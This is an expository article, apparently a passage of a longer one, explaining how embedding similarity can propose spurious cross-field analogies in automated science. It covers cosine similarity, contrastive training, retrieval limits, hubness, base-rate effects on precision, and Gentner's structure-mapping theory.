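# Spurious analogies in scientific discovery driven by embedding similarity

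## How machines look for connections between fields, and how a connection can be spurious

Scientific fields often solve problems using a method, finding or formulation from another field. This is called transfer. Epidemic forecasters adopted the data-assimilation methods of numerical weather prediction, which correct a running forecast with each new observation, and researchers who model crime adopted a description of earthquake aftershocks. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) lists both among cases in which a field recognised that another field had already solved its problem.

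No researcher can read all the literature that might contain a useful idea from another field, so systems that automate parts of science search for such ideas. Many of these systems use a model to turn each paper, concept or idea into a list of numbers, then look for lists that are close together. Two lists may be close because the texts describe problems with the same solution, or because the texts share a subject or a few words. In the second case, the proposed connection may be a spurious analogy, a resemblance that gives no basis for applying ideas from one field to the other.

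### From a text to a number

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts the model treats as alike get similar lists. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with a version that only requires counting how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word in a large body of text, in this case Wikipedia. For "cherry" the counts are 442, 8 and 2; for "digital" they are 5, 1,683 and 1,670; and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each word's counts define a point in three-dimensional space, and an arrow from the origin to that point has a length and a direction.

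Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how close two embeddings are, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v_1w_1+v_2w_2+v_3w_3}{\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}\,\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2}}$$

For "cherry" and "information", the top line is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The two arrows are about 442 and 5,188 long, and dividing by both lengths gives 0.018, which is nearly a right angle. The same calculation for "digital" and "information" gives 0.996, nearly the same direction. Without the division, frequent words would score high against almost everything because their arrows are long. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions, which counts can't produce because they are never negative.

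Current models learn the numbers that represent a text instead of deriving them from counts. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. The model then combines these lists into one, often by averaging, and the resulting list typically has a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Comparing a query with every document in a collection of millions would take too long, so an index limits the comparison to a small part of the collection and returns the closest matches it finds. Some systems add a reranker, a slower language model that processes the query together with each of these matches and reorders them.

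Which texts a model treats as similar depends on what it was trained to do. Baidya points out that a model trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words. A problem in one field and its solution in another can differ at least as much in wording.

### Where similarity enters the search

The most direct use is retrieval, in which a system takes a research problem and looks for papers that might inspire a solution. According to *TCA-SIR* (2026), which proposes a method for this task, existing approaches rank papers by topical similarity alone and so miss inspirations from distant fields. Shared words also cause irrelevant matches. *HyBIRD* (2026) gives the example of a proposal to improve model compression, which means making a machine-learning model smaller. A search may return papers on shortening sentences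 because they also use the word "compression", but the papers that would be useful are about how a small model can learn from a large one.

Other systems link concepts instead of papers. This idea is older than today's embeddings. King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that in 1986 Don Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by joining two literatures that did not cite the connection. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) does something comparable with vectors, treating the cosine between a material's embedding and a property's embedding as a sign that the hypothesis linking them has scientific merit.

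Researchers also use similarity to remove duplicate ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers had a language model write 4,000 seed ideas on each topic and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They treated pairs above 0.8 as duplicates, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. About 5 percent of the ideas remained, or some 200 per topic. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents, one of which scores the similarity of every pair of hypotheses, for instance with text embeddings. A filter like this can discard a sound idea because its wording resembles that of a weak one.

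In novelty scoring, by contrast, high similarity counts against an idea. *MindFlow* (2026) measures an idea's novelty by its distance from existing literature. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, retrieves related papers and adds 0.6 times the highest cosine similarity to 0.4 times the average, on the reasoning that one very similar paper is enough to limit an idea's novelty. An idea with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.5 gets a similarity score of 0.74, and a further formula converts high similarity into low novelty.

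Scores of this sort depend on how crowded a field is. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) observes that when novelty means lying in a sparse region, ideas in dense fields such as language processing look less novel than ideas in sparse ones such as quantum biology. To correct for this, *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) measures how isolated an idea and each of its nearest papers are, then reports the percentage of those papers that are no more isolated than the idea.

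A high cosine similarity raises a hypothesis's score when a system rates plausibility and lowers it when a system rates novelty. Neither score measures whether the idea works. A nonsensical combination of two fields may well be far from every existing paper, and a distance measure would then rate it as highly original.

### Surface and relational similarity

Most of this research relies on a distinction the psychologist Dedre Gentner drew in 1983 between similarity of objects and similarity of relations. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, explain it with the solar system and the atom. A planet and an electron have little in common as objects, except perhaps that both are round. But a planet orbits the sun and an electron orbits the nucleus, so matching planet with electron and sun with nucleus preserves the relation "orbits".

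Two systems have surface similarity when their topics, vocabulary or individual objects are similar. They have relational similarity when their parts relate to each other in similar ways, even if the parts themselves differ. Gentner called a comparison an analogy when relational similarity is high and the objects are unlike. She called it a "mere appearance" match when the objects are alike but relational similarity is low, as with a planet and a round fruit. Both kinds of similarity come in degrees, so many comparisons fall in between. Petersen and colleagues cite experiments in which surface similarity also affected which cases people managed to retrieve from memory, even though people prefer relational matches when they judge analogies.

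The atom also shows that one analogy can lead to both right and wrong conclusions. A central force holds the lighter bodies in an atom, as in the solar system, but electrons do not follow elliptical orbits as planets do.

A spurious analogy is a proposed connection between two systems whose resemblance does not support carrying a method, explanation or prediction from one to the other. Whether an analogy is spurious depends on what someone wants to carry over, so the same pair of systems can be a sound analogy for one purpose and a spurious one for another. Resemblances between relations can also be spurious, so matching relations instead of words removes only one source of error.

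### Five ways a proposed link can disappoint

*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a transferable paper: it must come from a different topic, address a problem analogous to the one at hand, and make a contribution that helps solve the problem at hand. A candidate can fail any of these conditions, and one that meets all three can still disappoint the researcher.

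*The two papers share only a topic.* Jung and colleagues' collection of problems includes how to obtain sequence information on cotton flowers cheaply when no cotton genome is available. A paper that built gene-sequence libraries for tilapia, a fish, helps with this problem, while a paper on putting a rabbit keratin gene into cotton to improve the fibre does not. Suppose, with invented counts, that the problem statement contains "cotton" three times and "sequence" once, the keratin paper "cotton" four times and "sequence" never, and the tilapia paper "sequence" twice and "cotton" never. The cosine similarity to the problem is then 12/(√10 × 4), or 0.95, for the keratin paper and 2/(√10 × 2), or 0.32, for the tilapia paper. Learned embeddings are subtler than word counts, but a strong topic can skew them in the same way.

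*The papers share a general approach but not a problem.* Two papers may both train a program to classify texts, yet neither may contain anything the other can use. Kulikowski asked three language models to judge pairs of papers from different fields. They rejected two pairs on text classification and one on spectral analysis because the papers in each pair shared a paradigm but not a computation. Kulikowski had labelled all three pairs genuine matches, so whether two papers share a problem depends partly on how finely one describes it.

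*The correspondence is real but transfers nothing useful.* Planets correspond to electrons, but astronomers' work on elliptical orbits doesn't help someone describe an electron's motion. Jung and colleagues instruct the language model that screens their pairs to reject any "unconnected mapping", meaning a plausible correspondence that does not address the problem paper's goal.

*The link is true and already known.* A system that suggested modelling crime on earthquake aftershocks today would be right, and late.

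*The link is plausible but fails when tested.* Protein design is a clear example, though the failed predictions there concern designed molecules rather than links between fields. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, reports that when researchers screened candidate proteins with AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts molecular structures, a substantial proportion of the positive predictions were false.

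A known link is valid, so it isn't spurious, but it lacks novelty. Validity and novelty need separate judgements because a system can score well on one by sacrificing the other. The other four differ mostly in how hard they are to detect. A reader can tell from the titles alone that the keratin paper is a spurious match. Only someone who understands both classifiers can decide whether they solve the same problem, and a plausible link that fails may show no flaw until the experiment is finished.

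### Missed connections, and how to count errors

Apart from the known link, the failures above are proposed connections that did not hold up. A system can also miss a real connection. One procedure for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements is called the "Kalman filter" in control engineering, "Bayesian forecasting" in the study of drug dosing and "data assimilation" in geoscience. The calculation behind Google's PageRank is called "eigenvector centrality" in network science and "Eigenfactor" in the ranking of journals. Kulikowski found that embeddings trained on topics and citations tend to place papers that use the same method under different names far apart. The same measure can therefore put the keratin paper near the top of a list and the useful paper near the bottom. Raising the minimum acceptable cosine excludes more false connections but also more real ones, and lowering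 it does the reverse.

Precision is the share of proposed connections that are real, so it falls when a system proposes more spurious ones. Recall is the share of real connections that the system proposes, so it falls when the system misses more of them. The base rate is the share of all candidate pairs that are real connections, and it doesn't depend on the system.

Kulikowski's test collection contains 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, of which 210 share a computation, a base rate of 3.6 percent. One search method, which first rewrites each paper without the vocabulary of its field, returned 1,000 pairs, including 183 of the real ones, for a precision of 18 percent and a recall of 87 percent. A much stricter filter then kept only the pairs on that list that agreed on four features of the computation. This left 33 pairs, 31 of them real, which raised precision to 94 percent but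 cut recall to 15 percent.

These figures come from a collection that Kulikowski built from methods already known to recur across fields. Real pairs are presumably much rarer in the literature at large, and rarity alone lowers precision. The list of 1,000 included 817 of the 5,602 unrelated pairs, or about 15 percent. If only one pair in a thousand were real and the search made errors at the same rates, then among 100,000 pairs it would find 87 of the 100 real ones but also include about 14,600 unrelated ones, and precision would drop below 1 percent.

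Language models make this arithmetic more pressing because they generate candidate connections in bulk. King warns that they can produce superficially attractive connections among almost any concepts, and argues that a proposed analogy needs to be tested on results not yet known. Ding expects the bottleneck in discovery to shift from generating hypotheses to evaluating them, since reliable experiments remain slow and expensive. A laboratory that can test only thirty of four thousand ideas has to rank them, and if it ranks them by similarity, errors in that measure affect which experiments it runs.

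## What closeness between embeddings measures

An embedding model learns similarity from examples rather than from an explicit definition. Its developers collect pairs of texts that belong together by some criterion, and training adjusts the network until the texts in a pair lie closer to each other than to other texts. A high cosine similarity between a problem and a paper therefore means, at best, that the two are related in the way the training pairs are.

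### Contrastive training

Each step of contrastive training, the usual method, starts from one text, called the anchor. A positive is a text that should end up near the anchor, and negatives are texts that should end up farther away. The network embeds all of them and computes the anchor's cosine similarity to each of the others. A formula combines these cosines into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The standard choice is the InfoNCE loss, which Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, write in a form equivalent to

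$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the cosine with the positive, $s_j$ the cosine with negative number $j$, and $\tau$ a small number, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences count. The fraction is the positive's share of the total. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches zero.

Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the anchor has a cosine of 0.6 with its positive, 0.7 with one negative and 0.1 with another. The three exponentials are about 403, 1,097 and 3, so the positive's share is 27 percent and the loss is 1.32. If training raises the first cosine to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.5, the share becomes 95 percent and the loss 0.05. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the total, which at the start is 73 percent for the nearer one and 0.2 percent for the other. Negatives that are already far away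 barely change the model, so Jung and colleagues supply nine hard negatives with each training pair, which are papers that look relevant but don't help with the problem. Without them, a model could lower the loss by ranking on surface similarity.

The loss also determines what the cosine measures. When the negatives are drawn at random, the model reduces the loss by getting better at identifying the anchor's partner among the candidates. By Bayes' rule, the best guess weights each candidate by how often it occurs as that anchor's partner, divided by how often it occurs in the collection. After perfect training, the cosine would rise with this ratio. Closeness would then measure how much more often two texts are paired in training than they would be by chance, regardless of why they are paired.

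Closeness between embeddings depends on which pairs of texts the model was trained on as positives. Take the problem of sequencing cotton flowers without a cotton genome. If the positives are paraphrases, the model learns to place restatements of the problem nearby. If they are questions paired with answers, it learns to place passages that respond to the problem nearby. If they are citations, it learns to place nearby whatever researchers on that problem tend to cite, much of it presumably about cotton. Training directly rewards moving the tilapia paper closer only if the positives are successful transfers.

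Most models built for scientific papers are trained on citations, including three that Jung and colleagues describe. SPECTER takes a cited paper as the positive and an uncited one as the negative. SciNCL first builds an embedding of the citation network and draws both positives and negatives from neighbourhoods in it. SPECTER2 extends SPECTER's training to several task formats. Researchers cite mostly within their own field, so this training tends to group papers by field. It also works against discovery, because two papers linked by a transfer that nobody has noticed do not cite each other, so they can't serve as a positive pair and may serve as a negative one.

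Citations between fields are also a weak signal. Jung and colleagues had a language model examine pairs in which one paper cites another on a different topic, and it rejected about 91 percent of them, mostly because the citation only gave background. A model trained with every such citation as a positive example learns mainly that the two papers are related in some way.

### When the cosine is arbitrary

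Even with good training pairs, the cosine may not be meaningful if training optimises some other quantity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a family of linear models used in recommendation. Such a model gives each user and each item, such as a film, an embedding. It predicts the user's interest from the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding up the results. Unlike the cosine, the dot product is not divided by the embeddings' lengths.

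Now multiply every user's number in dimension $j$ by some $d_j$, and divide every film's number in that dimension by the same $d_j$. The two changes cancel in each product, so every prediction stays the same. The cosine between two films $b$ and $b'$, however, becomes

$$\cos(b,b')=\frac{\sum_j b_jb'_j/d_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2/d_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j'^2/d_j^2}}$$

and this does depend on the scaling. Two dimensions are enough to see how much:

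| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predicted interest | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0.8 |
| (9, 1) | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | 4 and 2 | −0.8 |

The model makes the same predictions in all three rows, but someone who used the cosine to find similar films would call the pair unrelated in the first row, close in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

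Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large. One common penalty applies only to the product of the user side and the item side, so rescaling doesn't change it. Steck and colleagues show that when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another common penalty applies to the two sides separately. This makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they match people's sense of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted scalings and the separate penalty gave four very different pictures of which items were alike.

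Steck and colleagues propose training on the cosine itself as one remedy, and text-retrieval models generally do something close to that. They scale each embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, so stretching a dimension changes the predictions and training can correct it. The proof therefore doesn't cover these models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may be subject to different penalties, but their proof doesn't establish this.

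The warning applies more directly when someone takes cosines from a network, such as the older language model BERT, that was trained for another purpose. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested BERT's cosines on about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. Among the tenth of pairs whose shared word was most common, the experts found the same meaning in 54 percent, while a cosine threshold tuned on the data found it in 25 percent. The cosine varied with how common a word was as well as with what it meant.

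A given cosine similarity has no fixed meaning, even in current models. *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of patents on chemical formulations, reports that with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the scores of the best and hundredth-best passages differed by only 0.096. The embeddings captured the domain, but nearly everything in it had a similar score. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.8 that one group used to discard duplicate ideas, can therefore be strict in one field and lax in another.

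### How much one vector can express

A search engine needs more than a tendency for related texts to lie near each other. For each query, every relevant document has to score higher than every irrelevant one. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions this takes if any set of $k$ documents out of $n$ might be the right answer to some query. They require the relevant documents to lead the rest by a gap of at least $2\gamma$, and prove that the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

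$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries with different answer sets must point in clearly different directions, so a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only a limited number of them. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, sets of 10 from a million documents need at least 52 dimensions, and sets of 100 need at least 425. Sets of 1,000 from ten billion documents need at least 7,137, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest research models.

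This theorem's result depends largely on the gap. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) dropped the gap requirement in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* and proved that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for cosine similarity, however large the collection. Their construction needs exact arithmetic because the gaps can be tiny. When numbers are stored to a fixed precision, the required dimension again grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, as *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) recounts.

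In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues also found that when the collection is much larger than $k$, no number of dimensions can produce a gap wider than about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible once $k$ exceeds about 25, so the 425 dimensions given for sets of 100 would not be enough, and neither would any larger number. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to $k\log n$ suffices for a gap near the $1/\sqrt{k}$ limit. Too few dimensions are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a researcher who wants ten useful papers.

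Real models still fail at tasks for which their embeddings have more than enough dimensions. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with two correct answers. S and colleagues later pointed out that five dimensions are enough for this test. Leading embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct answers in their top hundred results, while a search for matching words scored almost perfectly.

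Researchers disagree about why embedding models do poorly on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about who likes what, using different items from those in the test. The share of correct answers that appeared in its top ten results rose only to 2.8 percent, so they ruled out unfamiliar material as the explanation. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the LIMIT data at random into training and test questions and raised that share from about 1 to about 40 percent. They attribute the low scores to unfamiliar material and to a mismatch between cosine similarity and what counts as relevant in the task. The different splits may account for part of the disagreement. In both experiments, the trained model still missed more than half the correct answers.

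In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the retrieval that document embeddings make possible with the retrieval that trained models achieve. They froze the document embeddings of 20 retrieval datasets and used the known answers to compute a near-ideal vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors recovered at least 95 percent of the relevant documents. Trained models, which must produce the vector from the query's text, rarely recovered more than half. On a collection of questions that share few words with their useful documents, a fine-tuned model recovered 98 percent of those documents for questions it had trained on and 25 percent for new ones.

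The 95 percent shows less than it seems to, because in a space of 768 or more dimensions, a procedure given the answers can separate almost any small set of documents from the rest, even if those documents have nothing in common. The experiment does establish that the models had memorised where the answers lay without learning a rule that carries over to new questions, which are the only kind that matter for discovery.

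One alternative is to keep a vector for each token. The system matches each token of the query to the most similar token of the document and averages the similarities. This can save space when a query combines several requirements, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as a search for clothing that is black or cream, in denim or satin, for the office or the beach. Agarwal and colleagues proved that as the number of requirements in such queries grows, single vectors need exponentially many dimensions, while the size of the multi-vector version grows only polynomially. In a shopping test, they trained one network to produce both kinds of embedding, and the multi-vector kind found about twice as many of the correct products in its top two.

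A search for a transferable paper also combines several requirements. Token matching works well in the shopping test because the product descriptions contain the words for the requirements, but a paper from another field may describe the same relation in entirely different words.

### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour search has another defect, called hubness, that does not depend on any single query. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while some points appear among those of none. According to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), Radovanović and colleagues described hubness in 2010. It grows with the number of dimensions, and according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), it arises from the geometry of such spaces, whatever the distribution of the points.

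*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in embeddings of images. In the least affected case, the researchers listed the five nearest neighbours of every image, so each image appeared on five lists on average. The most frequent 1 percent of images appeared on more than 20 lists, and 10 percent appeared on none. Without hubness, the top 1 percent would appear on slightly more than 10 lists, and fewer than 1 percent of images would appear on none.

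Hubs may be less of a problem in text collections. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows that hubs persist under cosine similarity, but argues that they weaken when documents form separate clusters by topic, because the centre of the whole collection may then lie outside every cluster. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), however, argues that popular topics crowd niche ones out of the short lists that reach a language model.

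In a search for transfers, a hub would be a paper that the system proposes for one problem after another, which could look like evidence of a widely useful idea. A paper that the system never proposes is a missed connection for every problem it could have helped with. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven corrections for hubs. A typical one lowers the score of items that are close to everything. This removes a geometric bias but doesn't distinguish a hub from a paper that really does apply to many problems.

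### Rare connections and small error rates

Even a similarity score without these defects would produce some false matches, because real connections are rare and, with enough irrelevant texts, some will outscore the right one by chance. S and colleagues demonstrated a mild version of this problem by adding about a million mostly irrelevant web passages to a collection of scientific documents. The share of relevant documents in the top ten fell by roughly 20 percent.

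Suppose a system examines a million pairs of papers, of which one in 1,000 is a real connection. It finds 80 percent of the real ones and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the others, its false-positive rate. There are 1,000 real pairs, so it finds 800. There are 999,000 other pairs, so it accepts 9,990 of them. Of the 10,790 pairs it proposes, 7.4 percent are real. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

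$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Real pairs found | False pairs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Recall 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Recall 40% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.9% |
| False-positive rate 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| False-positive rate 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |
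| One real pair in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| One real pair in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Perfect recall would raise precision by less than two percentage points. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would multiply precision by six. For half the proposals to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent.

Kulikowski's strict filter meets this standard, since it accepted only two of the unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of about 0.04 percent. If one pair in 1,000 were real, the filter, with its recall of 15 percent, would accept about 148 real connections and 357 false ones from a million pairs. Precision would be 29 percent instead of 94, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two errors.

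The calculation treats all proposals alike, which is too pessimistic for a ranked list. If the proposals with the highest scores are more reliable, someone who reads only the first hundred will do better than 7 percent. How much better depends on whether the false pairs near the top are random or share something, such as a topic or a hub.

A second check helps more when its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it keeps 80 percent of the real pairs and, independently of the first check, 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 640 real pairs and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 86 percent. But if the second check responds to the same shared vocabulary as the embedding and keeps half the false pairs, 4,995 of them remain and precision is 11 percent. Agreement between two similarity scores is weak evidence when both models learned from the same kind of pairs.

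### Better training pairs

Embeddings can record more than topics, because the network can use anything in the text that reduces its loss on the training pairs, including how the parts of a problem relate to each other. Jung and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They retrained existing networks with the ordinary contrastive loss, but paired research problems with papers from other topics whose ideas had helped solve them. The retrained models were better at finding such papers, even in broad domains left out of training. They also improved on AnaloBench, which tests whether a model can find a story that has the same relational structure as a given story but a different subject. So the preference for shared topics comes at least partly from the training data.

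Training on better pairs has limits. Jung and colleagues drew their pairs from citations and had a language model judge whether each idea had really transferred. Their models therefore learn from transfers that researchers have already made and that a language model can recognise, and transfers that no one has noticed may be different in kind. Specialised training can also make a model worse at other tasks. When S and colleagues trained single-vector models on data like LIMIT, recall on ordinary web search dropped by more than 40 percent.

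Closeness can help narrow a search even when it can't settle which candidate works. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), a test of searching for computer code, the best embedding model had working code among its first ten results for all 939 queries but ranked it first for only 33 percent of them. A reranker can make finer distinctions. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions from a small version of LIMIT at once, and it answered every question correctly. An embedding model, by contrast, fixes each paper's position before anyone has stated the problem. The tilapia paper gets a single list of numbers, which has to serve both a fish biologist looking for related work and a cotton researcher looking for a method.

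## When a shared structure supports an inference

One proposed way to avoid surface matches is to compare relations instead of vectors. A program that represented how the parts of the cotton problem relate to each other could skip the other papers on cotton and look for the same pattern elsewhere. Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy gives rules for finding such patterns, and researchers have built programs on it since the 1980s. The rules filter out many surface matches, but they give much less help in deciding whether a shared pattern supports an inference.

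### Gentner's rules

Gentner began *Structure-Mapping* (1983) by observing that counting shared features doesn't explain analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, and it doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

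In this theory, an attribute is a statement about a single object, such as "the sun is yellow". A relation connects objects or whole statements. Relations between statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve", are called higher-order relations. Under the theory's rules, people carry knowledge from a familiar system to a new one by dropping the attributes, keeping the relations, and preferring relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner called this preference the systematicity principle.

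The sun, for example, is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people who compare the solar system to an atom carry over only the difference in mass. Mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system of relations that depend on each other. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, and if the attraction between them were weaker, the distance between them would grow.

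All these rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their content. Gentner intended this, because an analogy has to be able to convey something new, including something that sounds implausible. Gentner considered the actual plausibility of the result "a separate matter".

### How the Structure-Mapping Engine scores a match

In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned the theory into a program called SME. In their worked example, a pipe connects a beaker of water to a vial, and a metal bar connects a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube. The researchers wrote each situation as a list of statements. In the first list, the beaker has a higher pressure and a larger diameter than the vial, and the pressure difference causes water to flow from the beaker to the vial. In the second, the coffee is hotter than the ice cube and heat flows between them, but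 the list includes no statement about the cause. Both lists also include a flat-topped liquid.

SME first pairs statements that contain the same relation, along with the objects that fill the same places in them. It then combines these pairs into the largest sets that are consistent, which means that no object has two partners and that whenever two statements correspond, so do their parts. Finally, it completes the pattern. If a statement about water is connected to the matched part but has no counterpart for heat, SME proposes the counterpart as an inference. For this demonstration, the researchers let the program match attributes as well, and it found three mappings:

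| What corresponds | Score | Proposed inference |
|---|---|---|
| Water and heat, beaker and coffee, vial and ice cube, pipe and bar, pressure and temperature | 5.99 | The temperature difference causes the heat to flow |
| Beaker and coffee, vial and ice cube, diameter and temperature | 3.94 | None |
| Water and coffee, as flat-topped liquids | 2.44 | None |

The score rewards connected systems through a simple rule: each match passes 80 percent of its own score down to the matches between its parts. Two contributions $x$ and $y$ to the same match combine as $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. The beaker and the coffee fill the same place in three pairs of statements, about pressure, diameter and flow. They receive 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63 from these, which combine to 0.93. The pipe and the bar correspond only in the statements about flow, so they get 0.63. The score of a mapping is the sum over its matches, which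 for the best one is

$$0.65+0.79+2(0.712)+2(0.932)+2(0.632)=5.99$$

The terms are the match between the two inequalities, the match between the two flows, the two matches of pressure with temperature, the two pairs of vessels and contents at either end, and the matches of water with heat and pipe with bar.

The highest-scoring mapping is the one a physics teacher would choose. But Falkenhainer and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure validity or usefulness, which they leave to other programs to judge. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) later added a structural evaluation of the inferences, which models part of how people judge plausibility.

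The example also depends heavily on how the researchers worded the two lists, which already contained part of the analogy before SME ran. SME pairs relations only if they have the same name, and the researchers had used "flow" for both water and heat. If they had written that water "flows" and heat "spreads", the best mapping would have lost the match that links water to heat. Even logically equivalent descriptions can give different results, because SME treats "the block is red" as an attribute, which it normally ignores, and "the block's colour is red" as a relation.

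### One definition, two outcomes

Recent work on scientific search uses a simpler version of the theory. Jung and colleagues, who adopt it for their benchmark, describe a research problem $q$ by a set of objects $O_q$ and a set of relations $R_q$ among them, and do the same for the problem $d$ that another paper addresses. An object mapping $M$ gives objects of $q$ counterparts in $d$. The relations preserved under $M$ are

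$$S=\{\,r(o_1,\dots,o_k)\in R_q \;:\; r(M(o_1),\dots,M(o_k))\in R_d\,\}$$

$S$ contains every relation of the first problem that still holds in the second after each object is replaced by its counterpart. The two problems count as analogous if $M$ covers at least two objects and $S$ contains at least one relation.

Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which learn from examples to generate new data, such as images. The method gradually converts the distribution of the data into a simple one, such as random noise, and learns to reverse the process. A 1997 physics paper describes how to drive a system from one equilibrium state to another. $M$ pairs the data distribution with the initial state and the simple distribution with the final state, and $S$ contains the single relation "converts". This mapping lets a solution transfer from physics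 to data because an equilibrium state in statistical physics is itself a probability distribution, so results about changing one state into another through small random steps can apply to data too.

A paper about sewage treatment could replace the physics paper and still satisfy the definition. $M$ would pair the data distribution with sewage and the simple distribution with clean water. The mapping would again cover two objects and preserve the relation "converts", because a treatment plant converts sewage into clean water. But nothing about settling tanks helps a program learn to generate images. Only Jung and colleagues' separate condition of usefulness excludes such cases, and the formula has no term for it.

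### Why a match can be cheap

Two descriptions pass the formal test if they share just one relation between two different objects, because $M$ can then be chosen to fit. Suppose a language model describes every problem with five relations from a vocabulary of twenty, such as "causes", "blocks" and "contains". If it picked them at random, two unrelated problems would share at least one relation 81 percent of the time. With a vocabulary of a hundred relations, they would still do so 23 percent of the time.

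Requiring a longer chain of connected relations makes accidental matches between two short descriptions rare, but large graphs contain a great many chains. Take two random graphs with $n$ concepts each, an average of $c$ links per concept and $L$ equally common types of link. The expected number of matching pairs of chains with $k$ links is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\left(\frac{c^2}{L}\right)^k$$

With 10,000 concepts, three links per concept and twenty types of link, chance alone would produce about 17,000 matching pairs of ten-link chains. If the links also had to point the same way, about 17 pairs would remain. In real graphs, a few types of link are much more common than the rest, which makes accidental matches even more likely.

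A language model adds to the problem when it writes both descriptions. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) describes a system in which a single call to a language model lists the objects and relations of a research problem and proposes another field that shares some of them. One of its analogies pairs sources of electrical activity in the brain with earthquakes. In the model's description, both involve "internal sources" that "generate propagating waves within a volume conductor", which external sensors detect. The model suggests borrowing an algorithm that locates earthquakes from small differences in the time seismic waves take to reach the same station.

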